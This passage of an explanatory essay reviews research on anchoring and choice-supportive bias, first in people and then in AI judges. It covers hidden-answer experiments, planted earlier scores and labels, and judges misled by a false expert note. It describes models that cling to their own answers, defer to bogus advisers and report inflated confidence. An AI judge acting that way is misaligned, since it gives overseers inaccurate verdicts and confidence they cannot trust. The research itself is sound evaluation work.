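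The experiment suggests that the ratio was close to 1, because half of the students were explaining the wrong relationship, whichever one is real, and they had no obvious difficulty. The students also learned in the debriefing that chance had decided which version they read, so they could have asked themselves how they would have explained the other version. Most of the surviving belief was therefore unjustified. Each step of a student's reasoning may have been sound, but the student had searched for explanations on only one side.

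An AI judge has more reason to keep its first verdict than people had in the firefighter cases, because nobody has discredited the texts it judged. If a judge scores a text twice, and the two scores are equally accurate with unrelated random errors, their average is a better estimate than either one. In the formula for partial adjustment, the most accurate final score would then give the first score a weight w of one half. A judge may therefore be right to give weight to its first score, but it makes a mistake when it gives weight to a number that contains no information.

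### Anchoring and its two explanations

In an experiment described in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, having rigged it to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference.

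Raising the number on the wheel by 55 points raised the median estimate by 20, a slope of 20/55, or about 0.36. This slope corresponds to the weight w for an AI judge that sees a randomly chosen earlier score. The correct weight was zero, since everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. The slope measures the size of the effect but not its cause, which psychologists have disagreed about for decades.

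Tversky and Kahneman explained this as anchoring-and-adjustment, in which people move away from the number but stop too soon. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001), argued that this happens mainly when people supply the starting point themselves. Asked when George Washington became president, many Americans think of 1776, know that the answer must be later, and work forward. Epley and Gilovich suggest that they stop at the first value that seems acceptable, which is at the end of the plausible range closest to the starting point. Most participants described adjusting this way when the starting point was their own, but few did when the experimenter supplied it.

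Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different cause in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997). To decide whether the Brandenburg Gate in Berlin is taller than 150 meters, a person briefly considers that it might be and recalls facts that fit. Those facts then come to mind most easily when the person estimates the real height. To test this, Strack and Mussweiler asked some people to compare the gate's height with a number and then estimate its width. The number affected these estimates less than it affected estimates of height. If people were simply moving away from 150, the number should have affected both about equally, but facts that suggest a tall building are less useful for estimating its width.

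The two accounts predict different results from extra effort. If people stop adjusting too early, paying them to be accurate should move their answers further from the starting point. Epley and Gilovich later found this for starting points that people had generated themselves, but not for numbers that the experimenter supplied. But Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson found in 2010 that payment also increased adjustment from supplied numbers when people knew whether the true answer was higher or lower. If the problem is selective recall, more thinking may only produce more facts on the same side, and people need to search for facts on the other side.

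An AI judge's first score fits neither case exactly. The judge produced the score itself, as people do when they think of 1776, but they know from the start that 1776 is wrong, while the judge has already put its score forward as correct. Knowing the direction of the error may also matter. A request just to "check your score" doesn't indicate whether the score is too high or too low, and a judge that found its score too high would still have to decide how far to lower it.

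### How much a second guess adds

In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), Edward Vul and Harold Pashler measured how independent people's second guesses are of their first. They asked 428 people factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then unexpectedly asked for a second guess at each. Half the participants gave it immediately and half three weeks later. In both groups, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging in an immediate second guess improved accuracy about a tenth as much as averaging in another person's guess would have, and a second guess after three weeks improved it about a third as much.

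The benefit of averaging two equally accurate guesses depends on the correlation r between their errors. The mean squared error of the average is (1 + r) / 2 times that of a single guess, so averaging halves it if the errors are unrelated and achieves nothing if they are identical. Suppose the errors of two different people have a correlation of 0.4, so that averaging their guesses removes 30% of the mean squared error. One person's immediate second guess gives a tenth of that benefit, or 3%, which corresponds to an r of 0.94. A second guess after three weeks gives a third of it, or 10%, which corresponds to an r of 0.80.

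The delay probably helps because people forget their first guess and the facts they based it on, so they have to work out the answer again from what they know. A language model that receives no transcript of its first answer has to do this even without a delay. The two guesses would still be somewhat correlated even if people forgot the first one completely, since a person with a mistaken picture of world aviation would use it both times. An AI judge with a fixed preference for long answers would likewise apply that preference both times.

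Other experiments use the two-response method, in which participants give the first answer that comes to mind and then think for as long as they like before giving a final one. Valerie Thompson, Jamie Prowse Turner and Gordon Pennycook, in *Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (2011), also asked participants to rate how right the first answer felt. When it felt right, people spent less time rethinking it and were less likely to change it. Relying on this feeling saves effort on easy questions, but it also makes people less likely to catch their confident errors, which most need checking.

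A low rate of change can mean that people's first answers were right, rather than that they failed to think. In *Fast Logic?* (2017), Bence Bago and Wim De Neys used a tight deadline and a simultaneous memory task to prevent deliberation during the first answer. Most people who ended with the correct answer had already given it under these conditions, so they had no error to correct when they thought further.

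*Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy* (Kruger, Wirtz and Miller, 2005) examined eraser marks on 1,561 psychology exams and found that 51% of answer changes went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another. Changes were twice as likely to help as to hurt, yet most students believed it was safer to stay with their first answer. The paper attributes this belief to regret, since people remember changing a right answer more vividly than keeping a wrong one.

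These figures cover only the answers that students chose to change. Students usually have a reason to return to a particular question, such as a misread word or a hint in a later question, and this selection probably made their changes worthwhile. An operator who asks an AI judge to reconsider every verdict removes that selection and should expect a less favorable ratio.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

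People who have to justify an answer while reconsidering it do much worse than the exam takers. In the second experiment of *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2016), 174 people gave quick answers to five logic problems, each with five options. They then saw the problems again with their own answers, wrote an argument for each answer, and could change it. The average score was 2.9 out of 5 both before and after. On the problem the researchers examined most closely, 23 people (14%) changed their answer and 141 kept it. People were about as likely to abandon a right answer (13%) as a wrong one (17%).

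Trouche and colleagues then had participants evaluate arguments supposedly from other people. For each problem, the screen showed the participant's own answer next to someone else's answer and argument. On one problem, the researchers secretly switched the two, so the participant's real answer and argument appeared as the other person's, and an answer they had not given appeared as their own. Researchers have used similar switches to show that people will defend choices they never made. The substitute answer was correct if the participant's real answer was wrong, and a common error if the real answer was right.

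An earlier experiment with 237 people used the same switch without the quick first answers. In each experiment, about half the participants said they had noticed the switch, and the researchers excluded them. Of the rest, 56% in the first experiment and 58% in the second rejected their own argument. The table compares these results with what the same 86 people in the second experiment did earlier, when they justified their quick answers to that problem.

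| Task | Gave up their answer | Gave up a right answer | Replaced a wrong answer with the right one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justified their own quick answer (second experiment) | 22% | 24% | about 5% |
| Judged their own argument as a stranger's (second experiment) | 58% | 43% | 69% |
| Judged their own argument as a stranger's (first experiment) | 56% | 41% | 66% |

During self-justification, people changed a fifth of their wrong answers, mostly to other wrong answers, and accuracy in this group fell from 53% to 43%. After the switch, accuracy rose to 64%. People gave up more right answers than before, but they corrected far more wrong ones. Greater willingness to change answers can't explain this by itself, since it would have raised the rates of abandoning right answers and correcting wrong ones in about the same proportion.

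The researchers may have analysed an unrepresentative group. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that people who noticed the switch tended to have done well on the problems, and that those who missed it may not have been paying much attention. This limits how far the result applies to careful reasoners. Inattention doesn't easily explain why people who missed the switch rejected their bad arguments more often than their good ones, because it would make the two rates more alike.

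A more serious complication is that participants who rejected their own argument had to keep an answer that the screen had wrongly attributed to them. Some of the 58% may have rejected the argument out of loyalty to that answer, without giving the argument much thought. Loyalty alone would produce equal rejection rates for right and wrong answers, so the difference between 43% and 69% suggests that participants did some real evaluation, but the overall rejection rate probably exaggerates how critical they were.

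Besides changing the apparent author, the switch also changed how many answers people saw. When they justified their quick answers, they saw only one and had to think of an alternative themselves. After the switch they saw two, one of which was always right, and choosing between two answers is easier than finding an error in one. To separate the benefit of an unfamiliar name from the benefit of having something to compare, an experiment would show both answers with their true labels, and the participant's own argument beside the real one.

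## What changes when a model can see its own earlier answer

Trouche and colleagues had to disguise people's own arguments as a stranger's. With a language model, Kumaran and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, could simply hide its first answer. They did this thousands of times to measure how seeing that answer affects the model's next one.

### The hidden-answer experiment

The experiments mainly used Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model. In one question, the model had to choose between 16.8 and 25.3 degrees as the latitude of Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was always about 50% higher or lower than the right one, and the model chose correctly about three times in four.

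The second prompt either showed the model's first answer or replaced it with "xx". It also described an adviser, presented as another language model, and stated its accuracy on such questions, from 50% (chance) to 100%. The adviser agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or gave only "xx". The researchers had invented the adviser, so they could choose its accuracy and answer. The prompt also told the model that it could change its original answer. Each of 2,000 questions went through all 36 combinations of these settings.

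The table shows the share of trials in which the final answer differed from the first. The figures come from the July 2025 preprint, which preceded a 2026 version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*.

| Adviser's answer | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | about 12% | 0% |
| Same as the model's | close to 0% | 0% |
| Opposite to the model's | 85.0% | 39.2% |
| Average | 32.5% | 13.1% |

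Blank advice is the closest to simply asking the model to look again. When the model couldn't see its first answer, it changed that answer about 12% of the time, a figure derived from the average and the other two rows. Blank advice gave the model no new information, so 12% is the noise floor. When the model could see its first answer, it never changed it in 12,000 trials, which corresponds to a = 1 in the earlier formula for flip rates.

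Confidence in the first answer also rose when the model could see it. The researchers calculated confidence from the probabilities the model gave each option, rescaled to match its accuracy on 40,000 other questions, and compared the final confidence in the first answer with what Bayes' rule would give. Blank advice contains no evidence, so under Bayes' rule confidence should not change. When the first answer was hidden, final confidence was on average within 0.001 of the Bayesian value. When it was shown, final confidence was 0.21 too high (for example, 91% instead of 70%). Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, which means becoming more confident in an option because one has already chosen it.

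A first answer can be good evidence for a second, for example if the model worked something out before giving it. Here the first answer was a single letter, drawn at random from probabilities the model could recalculate from the same question. When the answer was hidden, the model's average confidence was near-perfect, which suggests that it did recalculate them. The letter gave the model no information about the city, so it deserved almost no weight.

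Three other models showed the same bias. With blank advice, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its answers when it couldn't see them and 0.7% when it could. Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma 3 27B changed its answer about 17 percentage points less often when it could see it. For o1-preview, an early model that reasons before it replies, the rate fell from 42.6% to 18.1%, so reasoning first didn't remove the effect. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answers more often after agreement than after disagreement, and the researchers concluded that it couldn't follow the advice at all.

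### Copying, missing facts and authorship

The model must have been processing the question, not just copying the answer it could see. The researchers asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always got right, and in some runs replaced its answer with the wrong one. It abandoned the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own answer 8.8% of the time.

The same figures show that the planted answer still had some influence. The model ended on the right number in 91.2% of trials after seeing the right answer and in 74.5% after seeing the wrong one. The difference gives an a of about 0.17, even on an easy question. The experiment rules out blind copying where the truth is obvious, but the researchers didn't plant wrong answers in the latitude questions, where the model was often unsure. For an AI judge, comparing two good summaries is more like the latitude task.

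Another possibility is that a model relies more on information in its prompt than on what it recalls from training. If so, the bias should disappear once the relevant facts are in the prompt too. Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities with four-letter names, listed all their latitudes in the prompt, and asked the same kind of question. The model changed its answer much less often when it could see its first answer (17.2%) than when it couldn't (33.2%). The main text reports that this bias did not differ significantly in size from the original, while a figure caption describes it as significantly smaller. Either way, a large part of the bias remained. This matters for AI judges, which normally have the texts they are judging in their prompts.

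The bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size. Answers then changed 31.3% of the time with the first answer hidden and 33.2% with it shown, a difference small enough to be chance. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive to stay consistent with one's own choices rather than from anchoring on any earlier response. They compare it to an experiment in which people first chose between two directions for a field of moving dots and then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates leaned towards the side they had already chosen.

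However, besides changing the answer's named author, the new prompt included a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about the model's own answer. The warning may therefore explain some of the drop in how often the model stuck with the earlier answer. A cleaner test would include the same warning in both prompts.

Two later studies varied the attribution in other settings. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) used moral judgments, which are closer to evaluation than latitudes are. Each model received a position it didn't favor when asked afresh, presented as its own, the user's or another AI's. Models held to the same position far more often when the prompt presented it as their own past judgment. The effect was large in older models and much weaker in newer ones, so the figures for Gemma 3 and GPT-4o may overstate the bias in current systems.

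*Who Flips?* (2026) gave models an argument against their current answer. All seven models changed their answers more often when the prompt said that they had written this argument in an earlier session, by 7.1 percentage points on average. A tendency to stick with the current answer can't explain this result, since the attribution made the models less likely to keep it. A tendency to favor anything labelled as the model's own would explain both studies. In an AI judge, that tendency would mean that a false record of what it said before can move a verdict in either direction.

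### How a model can be both stubborn and oversensitive

The model also overreacted to the adviser's disagreement when its own first answer was hidden. Its confidence fell on average 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule.

Suppose the model is 80% sure of its first answer, and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. The odds in favor of the first answer are 4 to 1. The adviser would disagree 30% of the time if that answer were right and 70% of the time if it were wrong, so the new odds should be

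4 × 0.3 / 0.7 = 1.71,

which is a probability of 63%. Confidence should fall by 17 points, and the model should keep its answer. A fall 2.58 times as large would take it to 37%, and the model would switch.

An average of ratios can exaggerate the problem because it gives heavy weight to cases where the correct change is tiny. The confidence levels at which the model changed sides are easier to interpret. In a choice between two options, a model should give up its answer only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma needed much higher confidence than that to keep it.

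| Adviser's stated accuracy | Confidence below which the model should switch | Confidence below which it usually did switch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

In the first row, the prompt explicitly states that 50% is random chance. The adviser's opinion was no better than a coin toss, yet the model still deferred to it on most questions where the model's own confidence was below 77%.

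The model gave extra weight to disagreement and to seeing its own choice, but not to agreement, which raised its confidence by only about 1.1 times the correct amount. So it didn't have a confirmation bias in the usual sense of giving extra weight to supporting evidence. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too deferential to disagreement, but they didn't test this.

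The two errors can coexist because they have different triggers and move confidence in opposite directions. In the example above, showing the first answer would add about 21 points to the model's confidence. The model still overweighted opposing advice in that condition, by a factor of about 2.0, so the advice would subtract 34 points. Confidence would go from 80% to 67%, close to the correct 63%, and the model would keep its answer. This calculation applies averages to a single case, but the measured results follow the same pattern. With opposing advice, Gemma 3 12B was underconfident by 0.30 when its first answer was hidden and overconfident by 0.09 when it was shown. For the larger Gemma, the error with the answer shown was 0.007.

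A developer who tested the larger Gemma only with its answer in view and an opponent present would find its average confidence close to ideal. But the model is overconfident by 0.14 without the opponent and underconfident by 0.34 without its answer in view. The two effects don't reliably cancel in other models. GPT-4o gave in to opposing advice 87.9% of the time with its answer hidden and 83.8% with it shown, so seeing its answer made almost no difference. Yet it kept more than 99% of its visible answers when the advice was blank. An AI judge that never changes a verdict when simply asked to reconsider may therefore still abandon it after a single objection.

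### Confidence in one's own answers

If the apparent author of an answer affects whether a model changes it, it should also affect the confidence the model reports. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested this on multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. They put an answer either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. They did this for all four options of each question, so most of the answers in the model's turn were wrong, and many were answers it would never have chosen. The comparison therefore separates the effect of the apparent author from the effect of the answer's quality.

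Six open-weight models were all more confident in the answers that appeared as their own. The average gap was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence as the probability that the model called the answer true, 18 when the model stated a percentage, and 27 when it picked a phrase between "very low" and "very high". GPT-5.2 had gaps of 8, 11 and 22 points. The effect also appeared on mathematics problems and on questions without listed options. Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user, would have had the opposite effect, making models more confident in the user's answers.

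Besides authorship, the two versions differed in wording and format, which may account for part of the gap. The request for a percentage referred to "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other, and the user's version put the question and answer together in one message.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is. This improved calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, but the models were overconfident whether answers were labelled as their own or the user's. Only one of a question's four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. The average totals ranged from about 198% to 315% when the answers were labelled as the model's own and from 135% to 243% when they were labelled as the user's. When confidence is this inflated, almost anything that lowers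 it will improve calibration. Relabelling would be more useful to developers if it also helped models tell right answers from wrong ones, but the confidence scores separated the two poorly under either label.

A more basic problem is what a model's stated confidence measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer questions and rate their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to send it to a user or say "I don't know". The models had not been told about this decision when they rated their confidence.

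Kumaran compared how well a model's confidence in an answer predicts whether the model will send it and whether it is correct. The first measure takes pairs of answers, one that the model later sent and one that it withheld, and counts how often the sent answer had the higher confidence. The second does the same for pairs of right and wrong answers. A useless rating scores 0.5 on either measure and a perfect one scores 1. Across eight models and four benchmarks, stated confidence scored 0.16 higher on average for predicting the model's decision than for predicting correctness. Confidence taken from the probabilities of the answer options showed no reliable gap.

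Even if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, it could predict which answers a model sends better than it predicts which are correct. If the model withholds every answer whose confidence is below some level, confidence will predict that decision almost perfectly, however badly it predicts correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that the option probabilities could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted which answers they would send, with a median score of 0.64, but its median score for correctness was 0.49, no better than chance. So part of these models' stated confidence is a willingness to stand by the answer, unrelated to whether it is correct.

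This willingness seems to form as the model answers. In Gemma 4 31B, Kumaran trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity immediately after an answer, before any mention of the later decision. It predicted that decision with a score of 0.94, while a similar classifier for correctness scored 0.66. Just before the answer, the score for the decision was 0.68, so most of the signal appeared only after the model had answered, not from the question alone.

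To save money, a developer might ask an AI judge to reconsider only the verdicts it reports low confidence in. If Kumaran's results carry over to judging, this would select the verdicts the judge is most likely to change, which aren't necessarily the wrong ones. Its confident errors would never be reconsidered. Where the judge's option probabilities are available, those from the first verdict are a better guide to which verdicts to recheck, at least for models that don't reason before answering. The developer shouldn't take them from a later turn in which the first verdict is visible, because that measure rose by 0.21 in the hidden-answer experiment.

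### Authors and fresh readers

Having written a draft made little difference to how models judged corrections to it. Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, had four mid-tier models write texts under simple rules, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. A program identified the drafts that broke a rule and confirmed that a particular small edit would fix each one. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within the same conversation. A model from a different family, which saw the draft without any author's name, also accepted or rejected the edit.

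Models rejected 15.3% of the valid corrections to their own drafts, and fresh models rejected 20.4%. The 5.1-point difference could be due to chance, because with 85 drafts the 95% confidence interval runs from 12.9 points fewer rejections by models judging their own drafts to 2.7 points more. If models were protective of their own text, they would have rejected more corrections than fresh models did.

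The fresh reader was always a different model, which weakens this comparison because that model may have been stricter or more lenient in general. Author models from all four families rejected 14% to 18% of the corrections, while the fresh readers rejected 9% to 44%, depending on whose drafts they were reading. Most of the variation between families therefore came from the readers, and a strict set of readers could hide a bias among the author models. A better design would give the draft to a fresh copy of the model that wrote it, as Kumaran and colleagues did by hiding the answer.

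*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) compares how the same models judge an answer right after generating it and as outside judges of someone else's work. The models judged answers correct at similar rates in both roles. Their judgments changed much more when the experimenters hid the reasoning behind the answer, which suggests that persuasive reasoning can mislead a judge no matter who wrote it.

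These results don't contradict the latitude experiment, because the models had different information. An author who sees a proposed edit can check it against the text. A model that sees its own guess at a latitude and a blank from the adviser has nothing to check, so nothing weighs against its earlier choice. If this explains the difference, ownership should matter most when an operator asks an AI judge to reconsider without pointing to a possible fault, and least when the operator identifies a specific, checkable error.

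### From quiz questions to verdicts

*LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (Zhuang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to judging and also found favoritism towards chosen options, but its design is weaker. The experimenters had 19 models choose between two candidates, each with three good traits, three bad ones and three neutral ones. A model then explained what the neutral traits meant. Most models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits favorably or neutrally, and all interpreted the rejected candidate's negatively. The experimenters shuffled the traits between candidates in every run, so neither candidate had better neutral traits.

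The choice itself may not be responsible, though. A model presumably picked the candidate whose good and bad traits it preferred, and the same preference could have affected how it interpreted the neutral traits even without a choice. To separate the effect of choosing from that of the preference, Zhuang and colleagues would have needed runs in which the model evaluated the traits without choosing, or was told it had chosen the other candidate. The hidden-answer experiment is more convincing because it compares the same question with the earlier choice visible and with it hidden.

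An earlier answer can also affect verdicts on other questions. In *Written Once, Read Differently*, Armstrong (2026) wrote a "Yes" or "No" into a model's turn as its answer to one question, such as whether chess is a sport, and measured how this shifted its answer to another, such as whether chess is physically demanding. The shift occurred in all 22 models. When Armstrong removed one pattern of internal activity that was similar across topics, at most 17% of the effect remained. An earlier "Yes" made a later "Yes" more likely for some pairs of questions and less likely for others, and in one model a different system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) reversed the usual direction.

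Some of this may be reasonable, since the models in the main experiment answered as a randomly selected adult in an opinion survey, and a person who calls chess a sport may well be more likely to call it demanding. But many AI judges score accuracy, clarity and tone one after another in a single conversation. Their later scores may then depend partly on the earlier ones, and an operator who averages the scores as if they were independent will trust the result too much.

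One advantage of using quiz questions as a stand-in for judging is that they have known answers, so researchers can tell when a model was wrong to keep its choice. The bias also appears with invented cities, so it doesn't depend on recalling facts from training, and with moral judgments, so it isn't limited to questions with a definite answer. Both results are reasons to expect the same bias in AI judges.

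The size of the effect is much harder to generalize to judges. A latitude is either right or wrong, but two good essays can each be better by some reasonable standard, so a judge can more easily find support for whichever one it picked. The first answer in the quiz was also just a letter, while a judge's transcript often includes a paragraph of reasons. Those reasons may contain useful analysis, but they may also make a mistaken verdict persist, as the firefighter explanations did in people. Both differences could make a judge more likely to keep its verdict than Gemma was to keep its latitudes. On the other hand, this tendency appears to be weaker in newer models, and most judges can reread the texts they are judging. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues leave open whether the effect they found extends to subjective tasks.

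An operator can test why a particular judge sticks to its first verdict by running the reflection prompt in three versions, with the verdict shown as the judge's own, shown as another model's, and hidden. The wording should otherwise be identical, including any statement about how reliable the verdict is. If the judge changes its verdict less often only when the verdict is shown as its own, the cause is ownership, and removing the judge's name would help. If both versions that show the verdict make the judge equally less likely to change it than when it is hidden, the cause is seeing the verdict, regardless of whose it is, and the operator would have to leave it out altogether. Earlier scores may have the same effect even when the prompt doesn't state their origin.

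## Earlier scores and labels in the judge's prompt

In Infobip's refinement loop, the judge's prompt includes an earlier score but not who gave it. To measure the effect of such scores, Kapetanovic and colleagues chose them at random, so they contained no information about the texts.

The researchers had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts of "competent but not exceptional" quality, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight judges scored each text with three versions of the prompt. One version didn't mention earlier attempts, and another added only that the text was a revision. The third version also gave an attempt number from 1 to 4 and an earlier score between 0 and 3.99, below the pass mark of 4.0. The researchers ran every combination of judge, text and prompt 100 times at each of four temperatures. That made 192,000 calls, of which 185,271 returned a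 usable score.

The table compares the full version with the version that had no information about earlier attempts.

| Judge | Change in average score (0–5 scale) | 95% interval | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
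| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to 0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, although two of the drops were tiny. The intervals measure how much the result depends on which 20 texts the researchers used, and making more calls would not narrow them much. Claude's interval is wide because its scores fell far more on some texts than on others. The effect on pass rates also depends on how many scores lie near 4.0, which is probably why Gemma lost more passes from its small drop than DeepSeek-R1 did from its larger one.

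Scores for code review fell by only 0.05 on average, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for the other kinds of text. The standards for judging code are firmer than those for judging a story, which may limit the influence of an earlier score. However, the judges also differed most from one another on code.

A text that normally scores close to 5 has more room to fall than to rise, so any disturbance might lower its average. This doesn't explain the whole effect, because in 60 combinations of judge and text the usual score was between 3.0 and 4.5, and 50 of these averages still fell, with a mean drop of 0.23.

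### Does the size of the earlier score matter?

Kapetanovic and colleagues examined GPT-4.1 more closely on one piece of creative writing. GPT-4.1 gave the piece an average score of 5.00 when the prompt didn't mention earlier attempts, 4.80 when it called the text a revision, and 4.36 when it included an earlier score.

GPT-4.1's API exposes some of the model's next-token probabilities, and the researchers read them just before the judge wrote the first digit of its score. Without an earlier score in the prompt, "5" had a probability of 93% and "4" had 7%. With an earlier score of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9, "4" had a probability of almost 100%. The researchers describe this as a threshold-like pattern, in which the presence of an earlier score matters but its size hardly does. Llama 3.2 3B partly repeated the pattern, while two larger Llama models barely reacted to the earlier score.

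However, the constant first digit can't rule out that the complete score followed the earlier one, because 4.0 and 4.9 begin with the same digit. If GPT-4.1 followed the formula for partial adjustment, with a fresh score of 5 and a weight w of 0.25 on the earlier score, it would give 4.0, 4.25, 4.5 or 4.73 after seeing 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. All four scores begin with a 4, and their average is 4.37, almost exactly what the researchers observed.

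In another test, on a summary about relativity, GPT-4.1's complete scores did follow the earlier score, rising by about 0.27 for each point added to it. The average fell from 4.25 with no earlier score to 3.82 with one. A weight of 0.27 alone predicts an average of 3.77, so the size of the earlier scores can account for the whole drop on this text.

### For and against anchoring-and-adjustment

In the summary result, lower starting points led to lower final scores, as anchoring-and-adjustment predicts. The slope of 0.27 is also not far from the 0.36 that Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune produced in people. But two changes to the prompt give reason to doubt that the judge was simply adjusting too little.

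The researchers tried two changes to the judge's prompt on the relativity summary. One added an instruction to analyse the text step by step, with evidence for each criterion, before scoring it. The other added a warning to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision metadata.

| Instruction | Average with no earlier score | Average with an earlier score | Change | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
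| Standard | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | 0.27 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | 0.51 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |

The slope nearly doubled with more analysis. If the judge had simply stopped adjusting too early, more analysis should have moved it further from the earlier score. The result better fits Strack and Mussweiler's account, in which an anchor brings matching facts to mind. A judge that has seen a low score may look for faults, and a longer analysis lets it list more of them.

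With the warning, the average score still fell by 0.46, and the drop was about the same whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. Neither account of anchoring predicts this. In the earlier formula, w is close to zero and the constant b is about −0.46, as if the judge made a fixed deduction. This is probably because the prompt still revealed that the text was on a second attempt, which suggests that somebody had already rejected it. A control prompt with an irrelevant number in place of the score would help separate the effect of the number from that of this suggestion, but Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment lacks one.

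The warning kept the average just above the pass mark, but only because it also raised the scores the judge gave when it saw no earlier score. An operator who checked only whether the judge's scores still followed the earlier ones would have concluded that the warning worked. These results come from one judge and one text, so they can't show which instruction works best in general.

### Wrong labels in compliance data

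The 20 texts have no correct scores, so the researchers also used 441 messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns. People had labelled each message "compliant", "drifting" or prohibited. An older classifier, based on Llama 3 8B, had labelled 219 of the messages correctly and 222 incorrectly. GPT-4.1 then labelled all 441 messages again.

GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of the classifier's 222 errors (21.6%) when the prompt contained nothing about the earlier attempt, and 51 (23.0%) when it mentioned a revision. When the prompt included the classifier's wrong label, GPT-4.1 corrected only 25 (11.3%). All three rates are low. Without seeing the classifier's label, GPT-4.1 gave 146 of the 222 messages the same wrong label, so the two models share many errors.

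For the 219 messages that the classifier had labelled correctly, the researchers planted one of the two wrong labels at random. GPT-4.1's correct verdicts fell from 167 to 150, and 17 of the original 167 (10.2%) changed to the planted label. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because seven correct verdicts also changed to the planted label in the version with the warning, where overall accuracy stayed the same.

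The probability a of simply repeating the planted label, calculated as before, is about 0.46 for the first group but 0.08 for the second. Showing the label had a more similar effect on the odds that GPT-4.1 would give it, roughly doubling them in both groups, from 1.9 to 4.4 in the first and from 0.13 to 0.23 in the second. Under Bayes' rule, evidence of a fixed strength also multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which can decide close cases but makes little difference to clear ones. GPT-4.1 therefore seems to have weighed the label along with the message rather than copying it at a fixed rate.

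The warning was more useful here than it was for scores. With it, GPT-4.1 judged 74.4% of the second group correctly whether or not the prompt contained a planted label. In the first group, the old label still reduced corrections, but from 66 to 50, compared with 48 to 25 without the warning. Step-by-step analysis raised corrections to 82 when the old label was absent, but they fell to 50 when it was present. With this analysis, planting a label also reduced correct verdicts on the second group from 149 to 137.

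### Judges that can check for themselves

A judge that reads only a text has little evidence to compare with an earlier verdict. Some newer judges can run code, query a database and open files to check whether an AI agent has completed a task. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested whether this ability protects a judge from being misled by a false report.

The researchers had four judges assess about 980 completed tasks, including software repairs, database changes and web research. Each judge assessed each task three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. The judge then assessed the task three more times with an added note that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and was confident of the opposite verdict. The judge did not see its own earlier verdict. Automatic tests and other checkers supplied the reference labels.

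| Judge | Accuracy without the note | Right verdicts overturned | Wrong verdicts corrected | Accuracy with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.3% | 287 of 747 (38%) | 150 of 232 (65%) | 62.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.7% | 78 of 731 (11%) | 81 of 247 (33%) | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.1% | 169 of 707 (24%) | 126 of 273 (46%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 70.5% | 196 of 691 (28%) | 120 of 289 (42%) | 62.8% |

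Every judge was more likely to give up a wrong verdict than a right one, so the note didn't make them ignore the evidence. But they started with far more right verdicts than wrong ones. Opus, the most accurate judge without the note, had only 232 wrong verdicts to correct and overturned 287 right ones, so its accuracy would have fallen even if it had corrected every mistake. The last column also reflects a harsh test, because a real reviewer would often agree with the judge, and this note never supported the judge's verdict.

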